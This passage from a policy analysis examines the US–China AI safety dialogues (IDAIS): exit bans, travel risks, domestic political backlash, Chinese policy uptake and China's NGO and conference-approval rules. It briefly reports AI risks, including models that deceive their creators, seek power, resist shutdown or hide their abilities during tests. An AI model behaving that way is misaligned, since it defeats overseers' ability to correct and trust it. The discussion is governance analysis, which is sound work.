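- The commerce ministry and other departments may stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken rules such as those on technology exports in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for this ban.
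- A citizen who breaks the law abroad and harms national security may lose the right to leave for six months to three years after returning. A central government department can decide this, or a provincial government can do so after an embassy or another body has verified the facts.

Article 6 normally requires the authorities to give a person written reasons for a ban and explain how to challenge it. But they don't have to tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a scientist might learn of the ban at the airport.

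None of this requires an ordinary professor to get state permission to leave China. Huiyi Song and Chenxi Guan of the Chinese law firm Han Kun write in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) that the regulation deals with the most pressing needs first. In the Chinese version, they add that it creates no general requirement for exit approval. They do, however, see it as linking technology export controls to controls on people's movements.

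Others worry about how broadly officials will apply it. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that security crimes "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). In its weekly brief (2026), the advocacy group Human Rights in China highlighted the clause on conduct abroad. That clause could make a Chinese scientist more careful even at a neutral venue such as Venice, because they could be penalised after returning home.

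The clearest case of an exit ban in the industry came before the regulation. In March 2026 the planning commission summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, co-founders of the AI company Manus, to Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about Meta's $2 billion purchase of their company and told them they could not leave China, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). When a journalist asked about the bans the next day, a foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

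Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely bars people it may be investigating from leaving China, so the case is not a precedent for stopping someone on the way to a workshop. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, thinks the new regulation gives such exit bans a clear legal basis.

People who join by video don't have to cross a border, but some of the rules may still apply to them. Since July 2026, investment rules have restricted "providing technical guidance across borders" in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. A conversation about red lines hardly fits that description, but a detailed session on how to test a frontier model might come closer.

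### Going to Beijing or Shanghai

Most Europeans can visit China for 30 days without a visa. Americans need one unless they are on their way to a third country and stay no more than ten days. University professors can usually accept an invitation without government permission, though their university may have its own rules. But since November 2024, Texas has forbidden employees of state agencies and public universities to travel to China for work.

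The US travel advisory for China, as of September 2026, is at Level 2 of four, "exercise increased caution". Telangana Today's *US State Department flags surveillance, arrest risks for Americans in China* (2026) lists the dangers the advisory covers, including arbitrary law enforcement, exit bans, digital monitoring and the possible targeting of people with government or business ties. The British government also warns of detention under national security laws, and of exit bans on people involved in business or civil disputes. Foreign scientists attended the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024 even though the US advisory was then at Level 3, "reconsider travel".

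China sometimes bars foreigners from leaving, in some cases for years. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) describes the cases of Daniel Hsu, an American who could not leave from 2017 until November 2021, and of Cynthia and Victor Liu, whom the authorities kept in the country for three years. American officials objected that none of the three faced a criminal charge. The cases arose from accusations against their fathers, which is somewhat reassuring for a visiting professor with no family or business in China.

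Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, a political analyst and US citizen, in Yunnan in June 2026. The US government calls the detention improper, and China says Min Zin is suspected of breaking its laws. China is not known to have detained a foreign participant in an AI safety dialogue or prevented one from leaving the country.

Under Article 3 of the new regulation, Chinese immigration officers may ask for electronic data when checking a traveller's identity and reasons for travel. Many universities and companies already lend staff blank laptops for China, which protects files but makes it harder to work on unpublished research during the meeting. A false statement on the visa form can lead to an entry ban of one to five years. The local partner also takes a risk, because whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy.

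An employee of a frontier AI company crosses the same border as other participants but has a more cautious employer. None of the large Western developers has published a rule against staff attending meetings in China, and there is no documented case of one refusing permission. But Guest and colleagues expected in 2023 that institutions might keep people away from dialogues for fear of leaking technical insights to rivals. Some of that concern applies at any venue. American export law covers controlled technology that an employee shares with a Chinese colleague, whether in Venice or Shanghai, though it exempts published research. Meeting in Venice does avoid the risk of taking a work laptop into China. Anthropic's Sam Bowman still signed the statement from the Shanghai meeting, though he may have joined by video.

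Serving officials have the most to arrange. An American with a security clearance must report private foreign travel in advance and obtain approval, whether the destination is Italy or China. In practice a superior will examine a trip to China much more closely. Officials who attend in a personal capacity also usually lack the diplomatic protection of a government visit. In July 2025 the State Department confirmed that China had stopped an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving after a private trip. That employee wasn't attending a conference, but any government lawyer advising on a trip to Shanghai would know of the case. No Western government is known to have refused to let an official attend an IDAIS round in China.

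### The political cost at home

The best-documented attack on AI safety talks with Chinese scientists concerned a meeting for which the scientists did not travel abroad. On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a discussion at the US Capitol with Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. The two Chinese scientists, Xue and Zeng, evidently spoke by video, although the news site Domino Theory puts them on stage. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders thanks them for being up at seven in the morning, which was the time in Beijing. The time difference explains why Tsinghua dates the event to 30 April.

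Fox News accused Sanders of "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" and pointed to Xue's post at a university that the Communist Party funds and his role on a committee backed by the science ministry. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". The investor Marc Andreessen also criticised the event, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

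Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from both countries could too. Within two weeks the two governments were preparing to discuss AI risks. Sanders welcomed this in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* and asked them to let top scientists share technical information and develop red lines. Critics will find it harder to call such a conversation disloyal once the president is having one, though they can still object to who takes part.

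Nonprofits also worry about scrutiny of their foreign links. In July 2026 six Republican members of the House asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence American AI policy. Their letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), concentrates on campaigns against data centres and names no scientists' dialogue. But the members also asked whether groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. Nobody has accused the Safe AI Forum of any of this, but an American charity that organises meetings with Chinese state-backed institutes has reason to keep its funding easy to explain.

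American universities are under pressure too. The House Select Committee on China has published reports on research partnerships that it believes helped the Chinese military, and its chairman and colleagues have complained about $183 million that 34 American institutions received from entities tied to US adversaries. A professor's university may be more nervous about a trip to Shanghai than the State Department is. No scientist is known to have lost a job or grant for attending an IDAIS round.

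Chinese participants appear to risk little by being seen with foreigners when the message suits the government. Tsinghua I-AIIG publicised its dean's appearance at the Capitol, which it probably would not have done if it expected trouble. There is no known public attack in China on a scientist for joining these dialogues. But disapproval there would more likely come privately from a superior, so the absence of public attacks is weaker evidence of low risk than it would be in Washington.

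Guest and colleagues foresaw the American reaction, warning that outsiders might think participants were improperly engaging with adversaries and that officials might see a dialogue as unauthorised foreign policy. They advised organisers to point out that rivals have often cooperated to reduce shared dangers, and to invite people from third countries so that the meeting looks less like a bilateral deal. Gardels makes the historical argument at more length and presents IDAIS as an heir to the Pugwash Conferences.

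This is a good answer to the charge that talking to a rival is wrong in itself, but a weaker one to the fear that Chinese developers will learn how to build stronger models. To address that fear, Guest and colleagues suggest rules against sharing technical specifics and keeping discussions to conceptual questions. Neither reply fully answers critics of the Capitol event, who mostly objected to Chinese influence on American rules.

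### Who finds which place easier?

| Traveller | Easier place | Known refusals or bans |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese professor | China; Singapore is the easiest place abroad | None for an IDAIS round |
| Chinese company researcher or founder | China, by a wide margin | Manus founders, during an investigation; none for a scientific meeting |
| Chinese state employee | China | None for an IDAIS round |
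| Western academic | Europe, though China is manageable for most | None for an IDAIS round |
| Frontier company employee in the West | Europe or Singapore | None public |
| Serving Western official | Europe or Singapore | One US official unable to leave China after a private visit |

For Western travellers, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Singapore differ little except in the length of the flight, but for Chinese travellers they also differ in visa requirements. Those who already have a multiple-entry Schengen visa can use it for Venice and Geneva but not London. Singapore's visa waiver could save a professor weeks of paperwork, and it makes accepting a late invitation realistic.

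Meeting on neutral ground doesn't help a founder who needs Beijing's permission to leave, since the reported rule covers every foreign destination. An official might find a trip to Singapore more suspicious than three days in Geneva. Manus had moved to Singapore from China, and Fortune describes other Chinese companies that tried to establish themselves there to escape scrutiny from Beijing or Washington. How an official would decide is speculation, as no one has published a decision of this kind.

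All four countries have extradition treaties with the United States, so Chinese participants may still fear arrest there at American request. Italian police arrested a Chinese man at Milan's main airport in July 2025 on a US warrant for hacking. An academic facing no such allegations has little to fear, but an executive at a company under US sanctions might reasonably prefer to meet in China.

Chinese citizens who work for Western employers don't fit the table. Japan's Kyodo news agency, in a report relayed by the Thai site RYT9, describes the September regulation as covering Chinese nationals at private foreign companies, though it is unclear how officials will enforce it. For these employees, a meeting in Shanghai may be a trip home with the added risk that they can't leave again, so they have more reason than most foreign colleagues to prefer Venice or Singapore.

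## Does meeting in China win official backing?

Foreign scientists usually accept more trouble and risk to meet in Beijing or Shanghai than in Venice. One reason to do so is that a meeting in China may have more legitimacy with the Chinese government. Legitimacy can mean that the authorities allow the meeting, that officials come to hear its conclusions, or that the government later adopts them. The authorities allowed both Chinese rounds, and officials came to hear the conclusions of both. Chinese policy has since moved closer to what the scientists proposed, but there is no good evidence that the meetings caused this, or that holding them in China helped.

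### Permission to meet

In Britain or Italy nobody needs the government's consent to hold a private discussion about AI, so the government's views can't be inferred from such a meeting. In China a state-funded institute would be very unlikely to invite foreign scientists to talk about existential risk without its superiors knowing. The two rounds held there, with different local partners, suggest that somebody in authority had no objection. It isn't public who that was or whether they set conditions.

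Chinese institutions have since moved from allowing such meetings to offering more. At a Shanghai forum in July 2025, a representative of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, which conducts unofficial diplomacy, said it was "ready to organize more expert dialogues", according to Tsinghua I-AIIG. In March 2026, Fynn Heide led a Safe AI Forum delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for a seminar with Andrew Yao and others, and Tsinghua IIIS later publicised the seminar.

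But Chinese experts don't seem to need a Chinese venue to have their government's consent. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has a separate dialogue with American experts, which held its thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) records more than 30 participants, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. Tsinghua announced that round and the scientists' London round as openly as it announces meetings in China. Well-connected professors can evidently get permission to take part in either place. The Chinese venue matters more to people who would have to apply to leave the country.

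### Who heard the statements

The best evidence of access to officials comes from the second day of the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, when the scientists discussed existential risk with senior officials and company heads. They also presented their red lines, which are things that AI systems must never do or that developers must never let them do. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement".

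That description comes from the organisers, who published it six days after the meeting. They named one of the company heads, Kai-Fu Lee, but none of the officials or their ministries. "Senior" could mean a vice minister or the head of a department, and a polite host can sound enthusiastic about a text that the host's ministry will never act on. Still, the scientists presented a proposal to ban certain kinds of AI system to people from the government that would have to enforce the ban in China, which is more than most open letters achieve.

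At similar meetings after the Shanghai round, the scientists stressed that countries needed to work together to manage the risk of AI deception, according to International Dialogues on AI Safety. This time the organisers did not report how the officials reacted.

In Venice, the scientists and policymakers discussed how governments could carry out the scientists' statement. None of the signatories with policy roles could order a large AI developer to do anything, including Mary Robinson, who had left the Irish presidency decades earlier. But one was a serving official from Singapore, whereas nobody listed as a serving government official signed in Beijing or Shanghai. Signatures are useful because organisers can cite a named supporter for years, even if that person does nothing more, whereas an anonymous listener helps only by taking some action.

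It is unclear who received the London statement. The signatories addressed it to states and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Neither Tsinghua AIR nor Tsinghua IIIS mentions a session with policymakers or names an official who accepted the text. The Royal Society is a short walk from the main British ministries, so a private briefing would have been easy to arrange.

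The group therefore met officials from either of the two leading AI powers only at the Chinese rounds, as far as has been reported. The comparison is a little unfair to the Western venues, because London and Venice are far from both governments, and a round in Washington might have drawn American officials.

### Hinton's meetings and the World AI Conference

The Shanghai round ended on 25 July 2025, and the World AI Conference (WAIC) opened there the next day. WAIC is China's main yearly AI conference and has central government backing. The timing makes the round's access to officials harder to interpret, because many of the same scientists attended both events and some of the officials were in Shanghai for WAIC.

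Geoffrey Hinton had the most prominent meetings. On 24 July, during the round, he met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the party's Politburo. Yao was there too, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft. During the conference Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. These details come from Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. Concordia was close to these events, since its founder signed the Shanghai statement.

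Neither official account specifies which dangers were discussed. Shanghai Municipal Government's English readout, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), describes Chen's guests as experts attending WAIC and doesn't mention the scientists' dialogue. It reports that the guests praised Shanghai's progress in innovation, industry and governance. Concordia AI quotes a little more about safety. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", and the visitors replied that AI's opportunities came with challenges. Long said China valued both development and safety, and Hinton told him that AI must remain under human control.

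Hinton was much more specific in public. In a speech at the conference on 26 July, he warned that AI agents will want to survive so that they can achieve the goals people give them. The Chinese financial news service Yicai reported the warning in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025). The authorities evidently weren't trying to hide his opinions from a Chinese audience. Readouts of meetings with foreign guests tend to be bland anyway, and Chen may not have wanted to take a public position on whether AI could take over.

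Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with the officials too, and his later comments support this. Chang and Hsiao report in *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance* that he told the Financial Times he had discussed AI's dangers when invited to Shanghai, and that many Chinese officials understood the existential risk better than their Western counterparts. He is only one witness, and officials who want to impress a Nobel laureate will have read about his work beforehand. But the conversations apparently went beyond the pleasantries in the readouts.

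The dialogue itself probably produced little of this access in Chen's case. Schmidt and Mundie did not sign its statement, so the guests look like a selection of famous visitors to the conference. A year later, when there was no round in China, Chen still met another Turing Award winner, Richard Sutton, who was in Shanghai for that year's WAIC. Sutton had not signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2026), Chen invited Sutton at their meeting on 18 July to bring his research strengths closer to Shanghai's own. The published account contains nothing about catastrophic risk.

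The conference also gave the scientists a larger audience than a private dialogue could. Hinton, Yao and Yoshua Bengio spoke at its main forum, and Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield joined a panel there. One of the two plenary sessions that year was about development and safety, the first time WAIC had featured safety so prominently. An executive vice mayor of Shanghai and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, spoke at it.

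The Beijing round is the better test of what a round can achieve alone. Officials attended it in March 2024, nearly four months before that year's WAIC, so a Chinese round can attract them without a large conference nearby. The local partner, the Beijing Academy of AI, was presumably well placed to invite them. But when the most senior official known to have met any of the scientists did so, WAIC and a Nobel Prize probably mattered more than the round itself.

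### Which proposals appear in later Chinese texts?

Access is only useful if something comes of it. Each statement has some resemblance to a Chinese text that came out later.

| Round and main proposals | Nearest later Chinese text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024: prohibit AI systems with certain dangerous abilities | Company safety commitments, December 2024 and July 2025 | A list of prohibited abilities |
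| Venice, September 2024: emergency preparedness, safety assurance, research on verification | Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | A public body responsible for carrying it out |
| Shanghai, July 2025: safety checks on developers and verifiable global red lines | Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC, July 2026 | Any specific limit or means of checking it |
| London, April 2026: protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Chair's statement of WAIC, July 2026 | Legally required tests before release; anything specific on biology |

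WAIC released its Action Plan on 26 July 2025. The plan's 13 proposals include risk assessment, emergency response, shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, and a system for exchanging information about threats. Some of these are close to the Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), whose signatories asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and support independent audits. The Shanghai round ended only the day before the plan's release, so it can hardly have influenced the plan. Concordia AI points out that the plan appeared under the conference's name, not directly from the central government, and that nobody has identified who will implement it.

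In Venice, the scientists called AI *safety* a global public good, meaning that every country benefits when any of them prevents a catastrophe, and used this to argue for joint precautions. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead calls AI itself "an international public good that benefits mankind", in Xinhua's translation, mainly to argue for giving more countries access to the technology.

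A July 2024 report by several Chinese institutions, with Xue Lan as lead drafter, described AI safety as a global public good, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). That Carnegie Endowment study is based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. Two months after the July report, Xue signed the Venice statement, which was built around the same idea. In this case, the dialogue seems to have taken up an existing Chinese proposal.

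The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutions and China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Wei Kai, who have all signed IDAIS statements, and Fu Ying has been its main public spokesperson. At WAIC in 2025 it launched a framework of seven safety commitments for Chinese companies. CAICT, the ministry research institute where Wei works, leads the initiative.

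Companies that sign the framework promise to appoint safety teams, test models before release and disclose what the models can't do. They also promise to "proactively define realistic security and safety risk baselines", in the English text published by the technology news site IT Home. This leaves each company to set its own limits. The scientists' earlier proposal in Beijing was much stricter. It would prohibit developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators or help build weapons of mass destruction. The framework's closest equivalent is a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations.

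The commitments also have another source. An industry alliance had already published most of them in December 2024, when 17 companies signed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that they closely follow the promises that developers from several countries made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. That article, by the same three authors as the Carnegie study, notes that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled those promises. Companies from other countries had a patchy record too. AI Frontiers also reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of Chinese commitments, while Concordia AI says five new companies joined the original 17, which had included DeepSeek.

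The closest Chinese match to the Beijing red lines comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At WAIC in July 2024, the laboratory's Zhou Bowen proposed red lines for AI, along with "yellow lines" that would give early warning. A year later, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with specific thresholds for dangers such as self-replication, deception and help with biological weapons, and tested 18 models against them. But the laboratory cannot impose its thresholds on other developers. None of its staff had signed the Beijing statement, and the first to sign any IDAIS statement did so in Venice.

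In the chair's statement published after their July 2026 conference, the organisers of WAIC warned that frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asked leading companies to put guardrails on their models (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). Three months earlier, the London signatories had warned of attacks on hospitals, power grids, financial markets and air traffic control. This is one of the closest pairs in the table in both subject and time, and the scientists had met in Britain, not China.

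### What did Xi mean by "loss of control"?

Xi attended WAIC for the first time in July 2026 and gave the opening speech. Near the end he urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, the official English version). He didn't name any system that would be prohibited or any test that developers would have to pass. But Chinese companies study such speeches for guidance about what their government will want next, so a new phrase can matter even without a rule.

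Specialists disagree about how much Xi's mention of "loss of control" meant. Several commented in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin thinks it was his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She says "controllable" is an old word in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. But "loss of control" probably means that AI systems go wrong.

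Arcesati still doubts that China's leaders worry about the same thing as the scientists who signed the Shanghai statement. Those scientists fear that an AI system could deceive people and escape their control. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that took a broader view of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power in a society full of AI. On that reading, Xi might be as worried about people handing too many decisions to machines as about machines seizing them. But Arcesati sees one hint of the narrower fear in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, because an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself.

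Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was more impressed by the topic's prominence. Chinese leaders used to leave safety for the end of a speech or mention it in a list, she says, and Xi had also given it more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier. She calls this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" but leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects practical consequences, mainly more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. She also notes that Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI, which would be an odd choice if his main fear were a model that nobody could recall.

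The most favourable reading comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), updated in October 2026. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo presents the speech as part of a consistent Chinese willingness to cooperate, and quotes Xi's lines on human control and a global framework. It leaves out the sentence right after the one on human control, in which Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Xi was apparently asking Washington to loosen its restrictions while asking everyone to manage the risks.

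MIRI's memo contains stronger evidence than the speech. In September 2026 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI standards, warned that AI might improve itself beyond what people can anticipate or control. It listed deception and disobedience among the risks of models, and covered reports of systems that resisted shutdown or hid their abilities during tests. The Shanghai signatories have very similar concerns. Engineers who write standards have little reason to include these warnings just to please a foreign audience, so the warnings make Arcesati's doubts less convincing for the technical parts of the Chinese state, though not necessarily for Xi.

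### Other explanations for the change in policy

Much of the official language is older than the dialogues, which is one reason it is hard to conclude from these events that the scientists persuaded Beijing. A committee under the science ministry, chaired by Xue, asked in 2021 that AI always remain under human control. In July 2023, three months before the Ditchley round, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative is dated 20 October 2023, the last day of the Ditchley meeting.

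Xi's phrase about monitoring, warning and emergency response also has a domestic source. The Politburo used nearly the same words after a study session on AI in April 2025, before the Shanghai round. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, briefed the members at that session. At WAIC three months later, he warned that humans could lose control of AI that runs its own training. He may have followed the dialogues or reached the same conclusion by reading the same research.

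China's own technical progress is another plausible cause. Lu argues that officials treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, and take it more seriously now that those models are near the frontier. Singer and colleagues make a similar point about the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. If a Chinese company might build a dangerous system that spreads inside China, the leadership has a reason to care whatever foreign visitors say. Arcesati adds that any restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models could be meant to stop valuable know-how from leaking, even though they would look like a safety policy from outside.

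Diplomatic ambition may matter most in the case of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues believe the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. China had attended the 2023 Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their own safety institutes, and needed a body that could talk to them. Tsinghua I-AIIG describes CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with foreign institutes. In October 2025 CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own, which is more consistent with a diplomatic purpose than with a plan to test Chinese models.

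The dialogues may have contributed to all this less directly. Singer and colleagues name the Ditchley statement among the international events that made AI safety a respectable policy subject in China, along with the Bletchley summit and a 2023 statement on extinction risk published by the American Center for AI Safety. They describe Yao, Xue and Fu as policy entrepreneurs, people who use their connections to promote an idea inside a government. A statement signed by Hinton and Bengio is useful to such people when they argue with a sceptical ministry. But Yao, Xue and Fu were worried about AI before they joined the dialogues, and would presumably have kept advising their government without them. The ITU goes further and reports that the Ditchley and Beijing statements "informed" later official negotiations, though this could be true even if negotiators read the statements and changed nothing.

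One small piece of evidence favours a Chinese venue. At the Beijing Academy of AI's public conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark's remarks on a panel prompted several Chinese speakers to support a Chinese safety institute. Before that, according to Singer and colleagues, there had been no immediate sign that China would create one. The conversation might have gone the same way in London, but fewer Chinese officials and researchers would have heard it. On the other hand, the institute's supporters launched it in Paris, at an official side event of France's AI summit in February 2025. The Ditchley and Bletchley meetings that Singer and colleagues emphasise were also in Europe.

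An official's account of changing a draft after one of the meetings would be better evidence of influence. So would an unusual phrase that started in an IDAIS statement and then appeared in a government text. Neither has become public. "Loss of control" doesn't qualify because the phrase was already common among AI researchers, and participants in the CISS dialogue in Dubai had spent part of the November 2025 round agreeing on what it meant.

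### Whose prestige?

A critic could ask whether the Chinese government gains more legitimacy from the scientists than they gain from it. The government has its own programme for global AI governance. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 WAIC, and governments signed the agreement to establish it at the 2026 WAIC. The organization is based in Shanghai and focuses on helping developing countries build and use AI. Schaefer sees it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. Famous foreign scientists who come to Shanghai to ask for international cooperation can easily appear to endorse it.

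Shanghai's officials clearly value such guests. Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) advertised the presence of 12 winners of honours including the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize. Hinton's meeting with Chen produced a photograph and an official paragraph praising the city, but no specific warning. Chinese media use foreign approval in the same way. A national association of science journalists chose "AI governance" as one of its terms of the year for 2025. The citation in Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported that a *Nature* editorial had said China was leading global AI governance.

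Chinese participants can lend their prestige too, and they have less freedom to refuse. Wei Kai, who had signed the Shanghai statement, appeared on state television the day after Xi's 2026 speech. He said the speech showed China's determination to build a just and inclusive system of AI governance, according to Fudan University. He may well believe this, but as the head of an institute under a ministry, he could hardly have complained on television that Xi had left out the red lines.

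Hinton answers this criticism by arguing that if one country finds a way to keep superintelligent AI under control, others can use it whatever they think of that country's intentions. No government wants to lose power to a machine, so even rivals should be willing to share such methods. A photograph with a party secretary seems a small concession for the chance to explain the danger to a member of the Politburo.

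The argument works well for technical solutions, since a method of detecting deception is equally useful wherever it was invented. It works less well for institutions, because the intentions of whoever runs an international organisation affect which risks it takes seriously and whose standards it adopts. The scientists in Shanghai asked for an international body to coordinate red lines and verify that developers respect them. The World AI Cooperation Organization has a different main purpose, but a reader who sees the proposal and the organisation in the same week's news could easily confuse them.

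The emphasis on development is more than a Chinese tactic, though. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before one of the international meetings of 2026. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The scientists would probably have similar differences over priorities with many other governments, including some that do not want to follow China's lead.

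The criticism also applies more to WAIC than to the dialogues. The city's English account of the Chen meeting did not mention IDAIS, so the series lent very little prestige. Hinton lent his by speaking at the conference, which he could have done without attending a round. MIRI's memo shows an American organisation giving Xi's speech favourable publicity without any meeting. When the scientists met officials in Beijing in 2024, the meeting was not tied to a state conference, and the organisers wrote the only detailed account of what happened. Holding the next Chinese round in a different month from WAIC would keep that advantage, though Hinton and others would need a second trip to speak at both.

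## What limits open discussion at a meeting in China?

A foreign organiser may need a Chinese partner, who normally needs approval for the programme and the guests, and broadly worded secrecy laws apply to everyone in the room. Officials have a lot of discretion under these rules, so people may say less than they legally could. Chinese law doesn't forbid people to discuss whether AI could escape human control, and officials in Beijing and Shanghai came to hear foreign scientists' views on the subject.

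### What a foreign nonprofit has to file

China's law on foreign nonprofits took effect in 2017. The police administer it, and the Ministry of Public Security was its main drafter, according to NPC Observer's *Managing the Activities of Overseas Non-Governmental Organizations in Mainland China*. A nonprofit without a registered office in China can hold only "temporary activities" there, and it must have a Chinese partner that is a state body, a public institution or a social organisation. ChinaFile, an American online magazine, publishes the 2016 text in Chinese and English. The procedure is as follows:

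- The partner obtains whatever approvals the state requires.
- At least 15 days beforehand, the partner tells the local police the activity's name, purpose, place, dates, budget and source of money.
- The foreign nonprofit pays for the activity through the partner's bank account.
- Within 30 days afterwards, both organisations report in writing on what they did and spent.

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *FAQ* describes the filing as a way to inform the ministry, not to ask its permission. But the police can stop an activity if they think it breaks Article 5, which forbids foreign nonprofits from harming China's national interests or carrying out or funding political activities. The law doesn't define "political". A statement asking governments to prohibit certain AI systems is political in the ordinary sense, so an official who disliked a meeting could use this article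 against it. Both IDAIS rounds held in China ended with requests to governments, but there is no public sign that anyone objected on these grounds.

Police can detain the people responsible for up to ten days in serious cases where a nonprofit operates without filing, and for up to fifteen days if it spreads "harmful information" that damages national interests. The nonprofit may also be barred from China for five years. In practice, filing is routine for many groups. ChinaFile found that by January 2019 a fair number had filed repeatedly to run programmes beyond the one-year limit.

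It is unclear whether the Foreign NGO Law covers a three-day scientific dialogue. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* calls it uncertain whether short meetings need a filing, while ICNL counts an event as a temporary activity. Article 53 leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese academic organisations to other rules. The Safe AI Forum is a charity, not a research institute, but it brings scientists together and its Chinese partners do research. A lawyer could argue either way about whether Article 53 applies, so a cautious partner would probably file.

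### Who approves the programme and the guests?

Conference approval probably limits discussion more than the police filing does, because officials examine the topics and the names. Approval requirements cover state institutions generally. The Chinese Academy of Sciences bases its procedure on measures issued by the central offices of the Communist Party and the government. The best-documented version is the Ministry of Education's, which China University of Mining and Technology has published. The ministry's rules date from 2006, but Changzhou University cites them alongside a 2024 document, so universities were still using them recently.

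Under these rules the State Council, China's cabinet, must approve a conference that concerns the country's core interests or "major sensitive issues". It must also approve a high-level conference that a serving foreign minister or a former head of state will attend. The Ministry of Education can approve most others, but it has to consult the foreign ministry or another department in writing if a meeting of any size involves:

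- sensitive or ideological questions
- "sensitive" guests, including members of Western legislatures
- foreign journalists, or diplomats posted to China
- Taiwan

A natural science meeting with fewer than 30 foreign guests doesn't have to appear in the university's annual plan if it avoids sensitive political questions, but it still needs approval. Both Chinese rounds of IDAIS had fewer than 30 foreign signatories. The rules don't make clear whether loss of control counts as a computer science problem or a question of international security. An official who took the first view could have treated the rounds as small technical meetings, while one who took the second could have referred them to several ministries.

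Peking University's School of International Studies told its staff in 2019 not to invite foreign politicians, former politicians, serving officials or military officers unless really necessary, and then only with a separate application. Inviting Mary Robinson, a former head of state, to a university conference in China could have meant applying to the State Council. Similar rules might explain why policy figures signed in Venice while the foreign signatories in Beijing were nearly all academics, although none of the IDAIS partners in China was a university department and nobody has published the approvals for either round. A partner with such rules might never suggest inviting a policy figure, and the foreign organiser might never learn why.

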